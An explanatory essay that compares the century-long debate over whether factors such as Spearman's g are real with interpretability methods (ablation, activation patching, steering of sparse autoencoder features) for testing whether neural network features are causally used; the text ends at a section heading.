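# Can editing a neural network show that its discovered features are real? Ablation, patching and steering against the lessons of factor analysis

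## Why correlations alone could not show that a factor was real

Interpretability research tries to explain how trained neural networks produce their outputs. Researchers often use statistical methods to extract parts of a network, then claim that a part is real and represents something specific, such as the French language or the sentiment of a film review. Psychologists have made the same kind of claim since 1904, when the English psychologist Charles Spearman inferred a single general intelligence from the correlations among schoolchildren's results. A century of argument followed over whether he had found a cause of those results or only a convenient summary of them. Interpretability researchers can delete, swap or amplify the supposed cause in a network and watch what changes, which Spearman could not do with a child. How much these interventions settle depends on what the correlational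 evidence lacked.

### What factor analysis does

Factor analysis starts from the correlations among a set of measurements. When the same people take several mental tests, those who do well on one tend to do well on the others, and the analyst looks for a small number of unobserved variables that would account for the pattern. Such a variable is a latent factor: an unobserved variable inferred from correlations among observed measures. In the simplest model, which has one factor, a person's score on test *i* is

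x_i = λ_i f + e_i

Here *f* is the person's position on the factor, λ_i is a fixed number called the test's loading, and e_i is whatever is specific to that test, including luck. If the scores and the factor all have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the *e* terms do not correlate with the factor or with one another, then the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. For example, if tests A, B and C have loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, then A and B correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, A and C at 0.48, and B and C at 0.42. In a real analysis, researchers start with the observed correlations and work back to the loadings.

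The model also implies that, among people with the same value of *f*, the scores should not correlate, because *f* was the only thing the tests had in common. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003), in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, call this condition local independence and treat it as the basic idea of latent variable analysis. The philosopher Johnson (2014), in *Realism and Uncertainty of Unobservable Common Causes in Factor Analysis*, connects it to Hans Reichenbach's principle of the common cause, which holds that when two things are statistically dependent, some shared causal structure should be responsible.

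A one-factor model of three tests can hardly fail, because it has three loadings with which to match three correlations, but four tests can refute it. Four tests can be split into two pairs in three ways, and the model predicts that multiplying the correlations of the two pairs gives the same product each time. In Johnson's example the loadings are 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, and the products are 0.48 × 0.20, 0.40 × 0.24 and 0.32 × 0.30, which all equal 0.096. Spearman took equalities of this kind as the mark of a general factor, and they held approximately in his first data. According to the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2007), in *g, a Statistical Myth*, larger and more varied data sets soon refuted the one-factor theory, and psychologists such as Louis Thurstone moved to models with several factors. The general factor, by now written *g*, survived as the largest of them, or as the top of a hierarchy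 that analysts built by extracting factors from factors.

### The charge of reification

Reification means treating a statistical summary as a thing that exists and acts. It was one of the two main errors that the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould criticised in *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981), a history of attempts to rank people by intelligence. He argued that psychologists had computed an abstraction from test scores and then spoken of it as an entity in the brain.

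A summary of correlated measurements can be mistaken for their cause. Shalizi has his data-mining class reduce ten attributes of car models to two components, which together describe 83 per cent of the variance. The first rises with price, engine size, weight and every other attribute except petrol mileage, so "size" is a natural name for it. But the component is a weighted sum calculated from the attributes, so it cannot make the engine large. Borsboom (2006) applies the same reasoning to the "Big Five" personality traits. If they are principal components, they are weighted sums of test scores and cannot cause those scores, any more than a total can cause the numbers added to get it. They could be causes only if they were something else, such as latent variables. Socio-economic status is a standard example of such a summary. It is worked out from facts such as a person's pay, so a pay rise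 changes it.

Defenders of *g* reject the charge of reification. The microbiologist Bernard Davis, reviewing Gould's book, called the argument a straw man that rested on a faulty definition of the term. Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, struggles to see what is wrong with reification, and adds that if it is an error, critics who replace one general factor with thousands of small ones have made it thousands of times. These replies have some merit. Scientists routinely infer unseen causes from their visible effects, and the inference is a fallacy only when the cause doesn't exist. Showing that a factor is real or not therefore requires evidence that would have come out differently if the factor did not exist, and a table of correlations turns out to be poor evidence of that sort.

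### The same correlations without the factor

The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed why in 1916. He imagined a mind with no general ability in it, only a very large number of small abilities (he called them bonds), each independent of the rest. A test draws on a random selection of them, and the score is their sum. Say there are *N* abilities, each with a variance of 1, and that test *j* draws on a fraction p_j of them. The variance of its score is p_j N. Two tests share, on average, p_j p_k N abilities, and this overlap is their covariance. The expected correlation is therefore

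p_j p_k N / √(p_j N × p_k N) = √(p_j p_k)

Suppose tests A, B and C draw on 0.64, 0.49 and 0.36 of the abilities. If there are 10,000 abilities, A uses 6,400, B uses 4,900, and they share about 3,136. The correlation between A and B is then about 3,136 / √(6,400 × 4,900) = 3,136 / 5,600 = 0.56.

| Pair of tests | One factor, loadings 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 | Thomson's model, fractions 0.64, 0.49, 0.36 |
|---|---|---|
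| A and B | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 | √(0.64 × 0.49) = 0.56 |
| A and C | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 | √(0.64 × 0.36) = 0.48 |
| B and C | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 | √(0.49 × 0.36) = 0.42 |

Each fraction is the square of the corresponding loading, so the same match can be made for any number of tests. A particular random draw will differ slightly from the expected values, and the difference will shrink as the number of abilities grows.

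Thomson checked the result with a deck of cards and 5,220 dice. Shalizi repeated the exercise with 11 tests, 1,000 simulated people and 2,766 independent abilities. A single factor described 47.8 per cent of the variance in the scores, the loadings ran from 0.42 to 0.96, and the data comfortably passed the standard test for one factor (p = 0.709). Across a thousand fresh simulations, the factor described only 29 per cent of the variance on average. More worryingly, the test has little or no power to detect that the scores did not come from a single factor. Shalizi's lecture notes, *The Truth about Principal Components and Factor Analysis* (Carnegie Mellon, 2009), report 200 simulated samples of 50 people each, in which the p-values spread out almost exactly as they would if a single factor had produced the scores.

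If every test correlates positively with every other, the leading factor must load positively on all of them, whatever produced the correlations. Shalizi generated random positive correlations among five imaginary tests a thousand times, and the leading factor described 47 per cent of the variance on average. He puts the typical figure for real intelligence tests at about a third.

Shalizi concedes that Thomson's model is flawed as a description of actual minds because it imitates a single factor too well. Real batteries, such as the Wechsler intelligence scales, fail the one-factor test that the model passes. He also says that none of this proves *g* unreal, just as a stopped watch showing twelve does not prove that it is some other hour. Thomson himself, in his obituary of Spearman, allowed that there probably is a general factor. Later work has not settled the question. Bartholomew, Allerhand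 and Deary, in *Measuring mental capacity* (2013), fitted an updated version of Thomson's model and reported that it and the general-factor model are statistically indistinguishable, although they describe radically different workings of the brain.

Tredoux objects that Thomson's abilities are general intelligence under another name, since each can contribute to any test and the fractions, which Thomson assumed, play the same role as the loadings. The objection is fair against the claim that chance alone produces the pattern, but it does not show that there is a single cause. One cause and ten thousand would have different effects if someone could change them directly, which neither Spearman nor Thomson could do. Raising *f* by one standard deviation would raise A by 0.8 of a standard deviation, B by 0.7 and C by 0.6. Raising one of Thomson's abilities by the same amount would move any test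 that uses it by only one or two hundredths of a standard deviation. The chance that all three tests use that ability is about 11 per cent (0.64 × 0.49 × 0.36), and the chance that none does is about 12 per cent.

### Other ways to fit the same scores

When a model has two or more factors, different sets of factors can also fit the same correlations equally well. Suppose that vocabulary and reading tests load 0.7 on a verbal factor and 0.1 on a numerical one, and that arithmetic and algebra tests load 0.1 and 0.7. If the factors are uncorrelated, the correlation between two tests is the sum of the products of their loadings. The two verbal tests correlate at 0.49 + 0.01 = 0.50, as do the two numerical ones, and a verbal test correlates with a numerical test at 0.07 + 0.07 = 0.14. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives two new factors. All four tests load 0.57 on the first, while on the second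 the verbal tests load −0.42 and the numerical tests +0.42. The correlations are the same as before: 0.32 + 0.18 = 0.50 within each kind of test and 0.32 − 0.18 = 0.14 across them. One analyst could therefore report separate verbal and numerical abilities, while another reports a general ability and a leaning towards numbers over words. Both models fit exactly as well because rotation leaves the predicted distribution of scores unchanged, so more data of the same kind cannot help to choose between them.

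Even when the axes are fixed, the correlations do not determine the factor. If the loadings of tests A, B and C are known exactly, the best estimate of *f* from the three scores carries about 77 per cent of the factor's variance. The other 23 per cent can be any variable that does not correlate with the scores. Reversing the sign of this free part gives a second factor that fits the scores perfectly but correlates with the first at only a little over 0.5. In Johnson's example with four tests, the free part is 26 per cent. He shows that one choice for it spreads the ability symmetrically over the population, while another produces a small group of exceptionally gifted people.

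Correlations cannot establish the number of factors either. A model with *k* continuous factors has the same means and covariances as some model in which people fall into *k* + 1 distinct types, so correlations alone cannot distinguish five personality traits from six types of person. There may also be no latent variable at all. Psychiatrists usually explain the symptoms of depression by an underlying condition, but in *Network Psychometrics*, Epskamp, Maris and colleagues (2016) consider whether the symptoms might instead act on one another, with poor sleep causing loss of energy, and loss of energy causing low self-esteem. For yes-or-no answers, they prove that a class of such networks gives exactly the same probabilities as a class of latent variable models.

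Explanations that the available evidence cannot distinguish form an equivalence class, which richer statistics may sometimes shrink. In a note on *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010), Shalizi suggests, as an idea still to be worked out, that the geometry of the scores might distinguish Thomson's model from a factor model where correlations cannot. A few factors confine the expected scores to a low-dimensional plane, while thousands of abilities do not.

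### Must a latent variable exist to be measured?

Borsboom and colleagues argue, by ruling out the alternatives, that latent variable models make consistent sense only if the variable exists independently of the measuring. If the variable were only a weighted total of the scores, each new set of questions would define a new variable, and nobody could even state the claim that two halves of a test measure the same thing. Adaptive tests, which compare people who answered different questions, would be senseless. If the variable were a useful fiction, there would be no true ranking, so an examiner who judged John more intelligent than Jane could never be mistaken. Yet much of the theory describes how often such judgements go wrong. That leaves realism, though Borsboom and colleagues concede that an ingenious opponent might find another reading.

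The argument establishes what a researcher who uses the model is committed to, but not whether that commitment is true, as Borsboom and colleagues themselves insist. They cite a 1978 demonstration in which people tossed coins and the experimenter scored the outcomes as answers to test questions. The results perfectly fit the Rasch model, a standard model of ability, although no ability was involved.

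They also argue that a factor model of test scores describes how people differ from one another at one moment, which limits what it can tell us about intervention. On their analysis, "Einstein would have scored lower had he been less intelligent" compares Einstein with somebody else, although it sounds like a statement about him alone. With height, we can make the change in one person. Einstein in platform shoes could reach the upper shelves of the library, just as a taller man could, so raising him has the same effect as replacing him. Nobody had shown that for intelligence, and a model that fits a population need not fit any single member of it. Weinberger objected in 2015 that if a latent variable is a cause at all, it must be a cause within persons. Borsboom replied in *What is causal about individual differences?* that Weinberger had spelled out the strong assumptions on which the models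 rest. Unease about the whole subject persists. Replication Index's *Attack on the Pseudometricians* (2024) complains of a prominent personality psychologist who had compared latent variables to the Easter bunny a year earlier.

### What a neural network adds

Given an input, such as a sentence, a neural network computes long lists of numbers, one layer after another. The numbers at each layer are that layer's activations for the input, and a researcher with access to the network can read all of them. A component is any part of the network that a researcher can edit: a neuron (one number in the list), an attention head (a sub-unit that carries information from one word to another), a direction in activation space (a fixed pattern across many neurons), or a sparse autoencoder feature.

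The last of these comes closest to a psychologist's factor. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers look for better units among the directions. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that they train to rebuild the first network's activations under a restriction. It has to write each list of activations *x* as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary of directions, which it learns in the process:

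x ≈ b + s_1 d_1 + s_2 d_2 + … + s_m d_m

The directions d_1 to d_m and the constant *b* stay the same for every input. The strengths s_1 to s_m change with the input, and nearly all of them are zero for any one input. Nobody supplies labels, so a person or another AI model names each feature afterwards by reading the inputs on which its strength is highest. If these are all passages of French, the feature is named "French".

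Few writers in either field have compared this equation with the factor model, so the analogy needs checking point by point. The directions correspond to the loadings and the strengths to people's positions on the factors. Factor analysts look for fewer factors than tests, whereas the dictionary usually holds many more directions than the list has numbers. Sparsity also removes the free rotation, because a rotated dictionary would generally need more directions for each input. But the researcher imposed the sparsity, and a faithful reconstruction from a few directions does not show that the network computes with them. The strengths are also calculated from the activations, much as a car's size is calculated from its attributes. The reconstruction alone gives no more reason to think that a feature is a cause than to think that a principal component is one.

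Researchers can then edit the network, which had no equivalent in psychometrics. Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero, to its average or to its value on another input. Activation patching replaces a component's value on one input with its value on another. For example, the network reads a sentence about France while one component holds the value it had for a sentence about Poland. Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activations while the network runs. In each case, researchers can run the same network on the same input with and without the edit. If any randomness is held fixed, the edit accounts for the whole difference between the two outputs. Researchers can therefore run the kind of experiment that was missing for the sentence about a less intelligent Einstein. Psychologists could alter people only by means such as schooling or training, which change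 many things at once.

An edit that changes the output is not enough to support the claim that "this component is real and it represents X". Nearly any direction, including the rotated ones, will change what a network does if pushed hard enough. That claim involves four questions, and each raises a difficulty that also arose in the dispute over factors.

1. **Is the component used?** The output may depend on it, or it may only vary along with whatever the output does depend on, as a summary would.
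2. **Do rivals do as well?** Rotated factors fitted the scores equally well, and a different component, or a direction picked at random, may produce the same effect when somebody edits it.
3. **Is it one thing?** Thomson's thousands of abilities passed for a single factor, and a component with one name may likewise be a bundle of parts that can come apart.
4. **Does its name fit?** The name came from a person looking at loadings or at example inputs, and a component can be used, unrivalled and unitary while representing something other than what the name suggests.

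## What psychologists learned from interventions on people

Psychologists could never set a person's general intelligence to a chosen value, but they could intervene indirectly. They could keep children in school for longer, give patients a drug or coach people for a test, and then see which scores changed. Researchers were slow to use these interventions to test whether a factor was real. According to the philosopher Markus Eronen, causality played no significant role in discussions of psychological measurement during the twentieth century. He largely blames logical positivism, a philosophical movement that made researchers wary of causal language.

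### What must happen if a treatment acts through the factor

Researchers infer a latent factor from indicators such as test scores or questionnaire answers. The structural interpretation of a factor model is the claim that the factor itself, not its separate indicators, causes and is caused by other things. Researchers who study the causes and effects of a questionnaire's total score usually assume this. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt (2020), in *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation*, point out that a well-fitting factor model does not justify the assumption. The model would fit just as well if a treatment changed each indicator separately, or if each indicator had its own effect on health.

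They also prove that the structural interpretation has a consequence that researchers can check, even though nobody can observe the factor. Take the one-factor model, x_i = λ_i f + e_i, and suppose that researchers give a treatment to a random half of a group. If the treatment can affect the scores only by changing *f*, then the treated and untreated people have the same e_i on average. The difference between their average scores on test *i* is therefore

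D_i = λ_i × Δ

where Δ is the difference between their average positions on the factor. Since Δ does not depend on the test, dividing each test's gain by its loading must give the same number every time:

D_A / λ_A = D_B / λ_B = D_C / λ_C = Δ

For tests with loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, a treatment that raises the factor by half a standard deviation must raise the scores by 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30. Suppose the gains are instead 0.40, 0 and 0. Dividing by the loadings gives 0.5, 0 and 0, and no single change in the factor could produce all three. The treatment must have reached the first test by some other route, such as teachers coaching people on its questions. This refutes the structural interpretation, even if a single factor fitted the original correlations perfectly.

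But there may still be a factor. If three thermometers hang in a room and somebody holds a match under one of them, only that reading will rise. The room still has a temperature, but it is no longer the only thing affecting the thermometers. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt likewise say that a rejection does not settle the true causal structure, which may have several latent variables, none, or one that acts alongside its indicators.

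Under the structural interpretation, the same proportions must hold when researchers compare any two groups, not only treated and untreated ones. The groups could be people who later died and people who survived, for example. Researchers need not adjust for confounders, because under this interpretation a confounder could also affect the indicators only through the factor. If it affects one indicator directly, the structural interpretation is false.

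### Five questions about life satisfaction

VanderWeele and Vansteelandt tried their test on the Satisfaction with Life Scale, a questionnaire that Diener and colleagues published in 1985. People rate five statements from 1 to 7, and researchers add the ratings to get a total between 5 and 35. A single factor seems to explain much of the variation in the answers, and the 1985 paper has more than 34,000 citations.

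Kim and colleagues had already used the scale to study deaths over four years among 12,998 people in the Health and Retirement Study, a survey of older Americans. After they controlled for many other differences, people in the top third for life satisfaction were 26% less likely to die than those in the bottom third. They then repeated the analysis for each statement in the scale.

| Statement | Risk ratio for death | 95% confidence interval |
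|---|---|---|
| "In most ways my life is close to my ideal" | 0.75 | 0.61 to 0.91 |
| "The conditions of my life are excellent" | 0.79 | 0.66 to 0.95 |
| "I am satisfied with my life" | 0.72 | 0.62 to 0.84 |
| "So far I have gotten the important things I want in life" | 0.85 | 0.73 to 0.99 |
| "If I could live my life over, I would change almost nothing" | 0.98 | 0.83 to 1.16 |

The fifth statement looks different from the rest, but the table alone isn't enough to refute the structural interpretation, because the intervals overlap and a statement with a low loading should have a weaker link with mortality. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt therefore used complete records for 12,135 people to estimate the loadings and test whether a single difference in the factor between those who died and those who survived could account for the differences in all five answers. The test statistic was 57.25 on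 4 degrees of freedom. If the structural interpretation were true, it would average about 4, and a value as large as 57.25 would occur by chance about once in 90 billion samples.

That calculation assumes that the parts of the answers specific to each statement do not correlate with one another. If they do, the test could wrongly reject the structural interpretation. A second version of the test does not use the loadings. If two treatments both act only through the factor, they must change the indicators in the same proportions. For example, if one changes three indicators by 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30, another that is two-fifths as strong must change them by 0.16, 0.14 and 0.12. This version needs at least three groups, so VanderWeele and Vansteelandt made four, according to whether people had died and whether they had previously exercised at least once a week. Among 10,362 people, the statistic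 was 141.73 on 8 degrees of freedom, which is again very strong evidence against the structural interpretation.

These figures show that the proportions differ, but not by how much, since even a modest departure can produce a tiny p-value in a sample of this size. The study also didn't intervene on anyone's satisfaction, so it doesn't establish that any of the five attitudes prolongs life. Dropping the fifth statement might restore the proportions for mortality, but they could still fail to hold for other outcomes. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt regard the scale as a useful summary of several aspects of satisfaction and do not recommend abandoning it, but they also recommend analysing the items one at a time. If only one item affected an outcome, the total would still correlate with that outcome because the items correlate with one another, and a researcher who looked only at the total would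 attribute the effect to the whole scale.

Researchers can also estimate how much a treatment's effect varies across the items on a scale. *Item-Level Heterogeneous Treatment Effects of Selective Serotonin Reuptake Inhibitors (SSRIs) on Depression* (2024) does this for a common class of antidepressants. In its model, the drug's effect on each item of a depression scale is the average effect plus an item-specific deviation, and the standard deviation of those deviations measures the variation. Researchers can add a term to test whether the type of item, such as its subscale, explains some of that variation.

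### Why passing the test is not proof

If a scale passed this test with every treatment and outcome tried, VanderWeele and Vansteelandt would count that as evidence that the structural interpretation is approximately true, but not as proof. Another treatment might still break the proportions, and a departure from them might go undetected in a small sample.

A deeper problem is that a mind with no general factor can pass this check. In Thomson's model, tests A, B and C draw on 6,400, 4,900 and 3,600 of the 10,000 independent abilities. If a treatment, perhaps better nutrition, raises every ability by 0.005 of a standard deviation, test A's score rises by 6,400 × 0.005 = 32. The score's standard deviation is √6,400 = 80, so the gain is 0.40 of a standard deviation. The gains are likewise 24.5 / 70 = 0.35 for test B and 18 / 60 = 0.30 for test C. A half-unit rise in a single factor would produce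 exactly the same gains.

The treatment does not have to reach every ability, either. Raising a random tenth of them by ten times as much would produce almost the same gains. To tell Thomson's model from a single factor, researchers would need a treatment that favours the abilities behind one test over those behind another. Passing is therefore stronger evidence when the treatments are varied and some are narrow. Ten broad treatments that all improve general health could fail to rule out Thomson's model.

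### Does schooling raise general ability?

Researchers have studied schooling on a larger scale than any other intervention on mental ability. Norway came close to running an experiment when it raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine between 1955 and 1972, because the date each area made the change was essentially random. Brinch and Galloway used the test results of more than 100,000 young men entering military service to estimate that each extra year of schooling added 3.7 IQ points. But IQ combines scores from many different tests, so the gain could mean that schooling raised general ability or that it improved only certain skills.

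Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015), in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, tried to separate these explanations. They studied 1,091 people born in 1936, most of whom had taken an intelligence test at the age of 11 as part of a survey of Scottish schoolchildren. At about 70, the same people took ten tests, of memory, reasoning, speed and other skills, and reported how many years they had spent in full-time education. Ritchie and colleagues extracted a general factor, *g*, from the ten scores and compared three models, each of which allowed for intelligence at 11:

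- Schooling affects the tests only by raising *g*.
- Schooling raises *g* and also has direct effects on two of the tests.
- Schooling has direct effects on seven of the tests and no effect on *g*.

Ritchie and colleagues compared the models by the Akaike information criterion, which rewards close fit and penalises extra parameters, with lower scores being better. The model with *g* alone scored 53,515, the mixed model 53,506 and the model with only direct effects 53,496. The strongest direct link was with a test of memory for stories. For three tests, two of which require people to rearrange numbers or letters in their heads, the researchers could remove the link with schooling without significantly worsening the fit. A rise in *g* should have lifted all ten scores, so the pattern resembles the gains of 0.40, 0 and 0 in the worked example. It also agrees with Spearman, who wrote in 1927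 that education normally has little if any influence on *g*.

The ranking of the models stayed the same under several changes to the analysis. But when Ritchie and colleagues adjusted each score separately for intelligence at 11, the model with only direct effects beat the mixed model by less than 2 points. All three models also fitted the data well in absolute terms. So the evidence is fairly strong that schooling did not work through *g* alone, but weaker that it left *g* unchanged.

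No comparison of this kind could fully exclude an effect on *g*. Direct effects on all ten tests are statistically equivalent to an effect on *g* plus direct effects on nine of them, because any ten gains can be split into a general part and nine corrections. The data alone can't rule out, for example, that schooling raised *g* while harming three particular skills by just enough to cancel the benefit, though that explanation is contrived and most people would prefer the simpler one.

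The study also lacked random assignment to longer or shorter schooling, and a single test at 11 is an imperfect measure of participants' earlier ability. Almost sixty years passed between school and the later tests, so Ritchie and colleagues could have missed a rise in *g* that faded with age.

### Interventions that change too much

Researchers can observe from outside whether someone attends school or takes a drug. It is much harder to show that a mental state causes something else, because that requires changing the mental state on its own. Eronen and Bringmann (2021) discuss this problem in *The Theory Crisis in Psychology*, using the interventionist theory of causation. On this theory, *X* causes *Y* if intervening on *X* can change *Y* while other variables stay fixed. The intervention must not affect *Y* by any route that bypasses *X*. A drug trial breaks this rule if the pill contains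 another ingredient that helps patients recover.

A fat-handed intervention changes relevant variables other than its target. Eronen and Bringmann argue that interventions on mental states are typically fat-handed, because psychologists can influence thoughts and feelings only through instructions, tasks and other external stimuli. For example, nobody knows how to make people feel that they have lost control without also changing their motivation, attention or anxiety.

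Research on "ego depletion" shows how an intervention can change more than the variable it targets. In a typical experiment, people resist eating cookies and then do worse on a second task that requires self-control, such as a difficult puzzle. The original explanation was that self-control draws on a limited resource, which the first task uses up. But resisting cookies may also make people frustrated, angry or less motivated, and any of these could explain the worse performance. The effect itself is also in doubt. In 2016, several laboratories ran a preregistered replication and found an average effect of only 0.04 standard deviations.

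Psychologists also have difficulty telling how fat-handed an intervention was. They measure mental states indirectly, through what people report and how they behave, so they may not notice that a second state changed along with the first. Eronen (2020), in *Causal discovery and the problem of psychological interventions*, adds that these interventions are usually "soft", meaning they influence a variable without completely determining its value. Most findings from these interventions, like factor models, describe populations and may not hold for any individual.

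The proportional-effects test can detect an intervention's side effects on the indicators but not on other variables. For example, a training course might raise *f* by half a unit and also make people more ambitious, and ambition might affect earnings but not test scores. Scores on the three tests would rise by 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30, as the structural interpretation requires, but it would be wrong to attribute the whole rise in earnings to the factor.

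### The same change made in different ways

An intervention that changes only its target can still have an unpredictable effect if the target's parts have different effects. Spirtes and Scheines call such a manipulation ambiguous. In *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (2004), they imagine researchers who find that high total cholesterol is associated with heart disease and recommend diets that lower total cholesterol. The researchers don't know that the total combines HDL, which protects against heart disease, and LDL, which causes it.

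Spirtes and Scheines give each part two levels, low and high, and call the total "medium" when one part is high and the other is low. The probabilities are invented for the example:

| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Probability of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.4 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.1 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.8 |
| High | High | High | 0.3 |

Setting total cholesterol to medium could therefore give a probability of heart disease of 0.1 or 0.8. With the frequencies they assume for the two parts, 48 per cent of the population has heart disease, so the same instruction could greatly help people or seriously harm them. Among people whose total is already medium, the rate is 61 per cent, which neither intervention would produce.

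A randomised trial would not reveal the problem. If the trial drug raised HDL and lowered LDL, the researchers would find a rate of 0.1 and might conclude that medium cholesterol is safe. Their results would not show that another drug with the same effect on total cholesterol could give a rate of 0.8. *Well defined interventions and causal variable choice* points out that this ambiguity remains even without confounding or random error, because total cholesterol is the wrong variable to treat as the cause.

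A variable made of parts can still have a determinate effect, however. In a second example, Spirtes and Scheines suppose that only total cholesterol matters, so a medium level gives a 0.3 probability of heart disease whichever part is high. Treating total cholesterol as a single variable then does no harm. But the same total can have an ambiguous effect on another outcome. They include a separate disease that depends on HDL alone, and its rate still varies with how somebody produced the medium total.

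The total score on a set of mental tests combines scores on different skills. A school could raise it by teaching vocabulary or by giving practice with puzzles, and pupils with equal gains might do differently in later life depending on which they received. Whether it is safe to treat the total as one cause depends on the outcome being studied.

### What a direct edit removes and what it leaves

Researchers who edit a neural network avoid some of these difficulties, but only partly:

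| Difficulty with people | What a direct edit removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| People who receive a treatment may differ from those who do not. | One network serves as its own control. | The effect may be different on inputs that nobody has tried. |
| Tasks and instructions reach mental states indirectly and do not fix their values. | Researchers can write exact numbers into the activations. | Those numbers may serve several purposes, so the edit can still be fat-handed. |
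| Self-reports are a poor record of what an intervention changed. | Researchers can read every activation that changed. | Activations have no labels, so it may be unclear what a change means. |
| The same change in a total can come from different changes in its parts. | Researchers can specify an edit exactly, and others can repeat it. | Many different edits may fit a description such as "removing French", and their effects may differ. |
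| An average over a population may not describe any individual. | Researchers can measure the effect on each input. | An average over many inputs can still hide opposite effects. |
| Broad treatments may not distinguish one cause from thousands. | Researchers can make thousands of narrow edits. | Parts that move together under every edit tried will still look like one thing. |

Psychologists who apply the proportional-effects test know which scores should respond to a change in a factor, because they inferred the factor from those scores. But researchers who steer a network have to decide which outputs count as indicators and in what proportions they should move. Unless they decide before the edit, they could interpret almost any pattern of changes as the expected one.

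## Choosing an edit and testing whether a component is used

To find out whether a network uses a component, a researcher changes the component's value and checks whether the output changes. The researcher has to choose the replacement value, the inputs and how to measure the output, and different choices can give opposite answers about the same component.

### How each edit works

Write *a(x)* for the component's value when the network processes an input *x*, and *M* for a measure of the output, such as how strongly the network favours the right answer. Every edit replaces *a(x)* with a new value *v* and lets the network compute the later layers as usual. The effect of the edit is

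effect = M(x, with a set to v) − M(x)

The three kinds of ablation differ in their choice of *v*:

- In zero ablation, v = 0.
- In mean ablation, *v* is the component's average value over a large sample of text.
- In resampling ablation, v = a(x′), the component's value on some other input x′.

If the component is a direction *d* of length 1, its value is the dot product h · d, which measures how far the layer's activations *h* extend along *d*. Setting that value to *v* means replacing *h* with

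h′ = h − (h · d) d + v d

For a sparse autoencoder feature with strength *s*, zero ablation subtracts the feature's own term, so h′ = h − s d.

The choice between zero and the average can matter a great deal. Suppose a neuron's value is about 5 on most text and 6 on French text. On a French sentence, zero ablation lowers it by 6, but only 1 of those 6 units distinguishes French from other text. The output may get worse for reasons unrelated to French, because the later layers have rarely received a value so far below 5. If the average is 5.1, mean ablation lowers the neuron by only 0.9. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call mean ablation slightly more principled for this reason. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, makes an exception for sparse autoencoder features, which are normally zero.

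Activation patching uses two prompts that differ in one respect. A typical experiment has three runs:

1. Run the network on a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and save the component's value.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in", and record the output.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but replace the component's value with the saved one.

If the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", the component carries something that distinguishes the two landmarks. Researchers usually measure the movement with logits, the raw scores that a language model gives to each possible next word before it turns them into probabilities. The logit difference (LD) is the score for "Paris" minus the score for "Rome". Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, scale it so that 0 means no recovery and 1 means full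 recovery:

share restored = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

For example, if the logit difference is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run, the patch has restored (2 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 0.75 of the behaviour.

Researchers can also patch in the opposite direction, by running the clean prompt with a value from the corrupted one and checking what breaks. Heimersheim and Nanda call this "noising" and the first procedure "denoising", but "corrupting patch" and "restoring patch" are plainer names. A corrupting patch is the same operation as resampling ablation, except that the researcher picks the input for contrast.

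Patching has an advantage over the other ablations because researchers choose the input that supplies the replacement activations. The activations for "The Colosseum is in" reflect many facts at once, including that the sentence is English, that it mentions a particular landmark and that it concerns a location. Patching from an Italian version of the sentence targets the language, and patching from "The Louvre is in" targets the landmark. But patching can detect only components whose activations differ between the prompts. Patching between a sentence about Angela Merkel and one about Joe Biden will not find a component that represents political leaders in general, because its value is the same in both.

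Steering along a direction *d* needs no second prompt, only a number *α* that sets the size of the push:

h′ = h + αd

A positive *α* pushes the activations along the direction and a negative one the other way. Features differ in their normal range, so the same *α* may be tiny for one and enormous for another. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), a study of how a language model represents the characters it plays, therefore uses h′ = h + αmd, where *m* is the feature's highest strength anywhere in the study's texts. It sets *α* to 2 and −2, which are strong pushes, to make the effects easy to see.

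| Edit | What an effect supports | What the absence of an effect may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation or corrupting patch | On these inputs, the network needs the component's usual value. | The network does not use the component, another component does the same job, or the new value was too similar to the old one. |
| Restoring patch | On these inputs, the clean value is enough to bring the behaviour back. | The network does not use the value, or needs other clean values as well. |
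| Steering | Later layers respond to this direction at this strength. | Nothing responds to the direction, the push was too weak, or later layers cancelled it. |

### Necessary and sufficient

Heimersheim and Nanda describe a corrupting patch as a test of whether a value is necessary to maintain a behaviour, and a restoring patch as a test of whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Neither property implies the other.

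They illustrate the difference with an imaginary network that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". A neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together and raises the score of "Prize". The corrupted prompt is a pair of random words. If researchers corrupt any one of the head, the neuron or the two words, the network no longer answers "Prize", so each of them is necessary. If they instead restore these parts one at a time, only restoring the neuron brings the answer back. Restoring the head supplies "Nobel", but "Peace" is still missing.

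Restoring the neuron's clean value brings the behaviour back because that value already contains the results of the earlier computation, so the test doesn't show that the neuron produces the behaviour alone. Restoring every activation in a network's final layer would always bring the behaviour back, but it would not show how the network produced it. The later a component comes in the network, the less researchers learn from finding that its value is sufficient.

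Both terms apply only to the inputs the researchers tried. A component that is necessary for completing "Nobel Peace" may not matter for completing "Pulitzer". A restoring patch also relies on everything the corrupted prompt still supplies, such as the sentence's grammar.

### How the measure changes the answer

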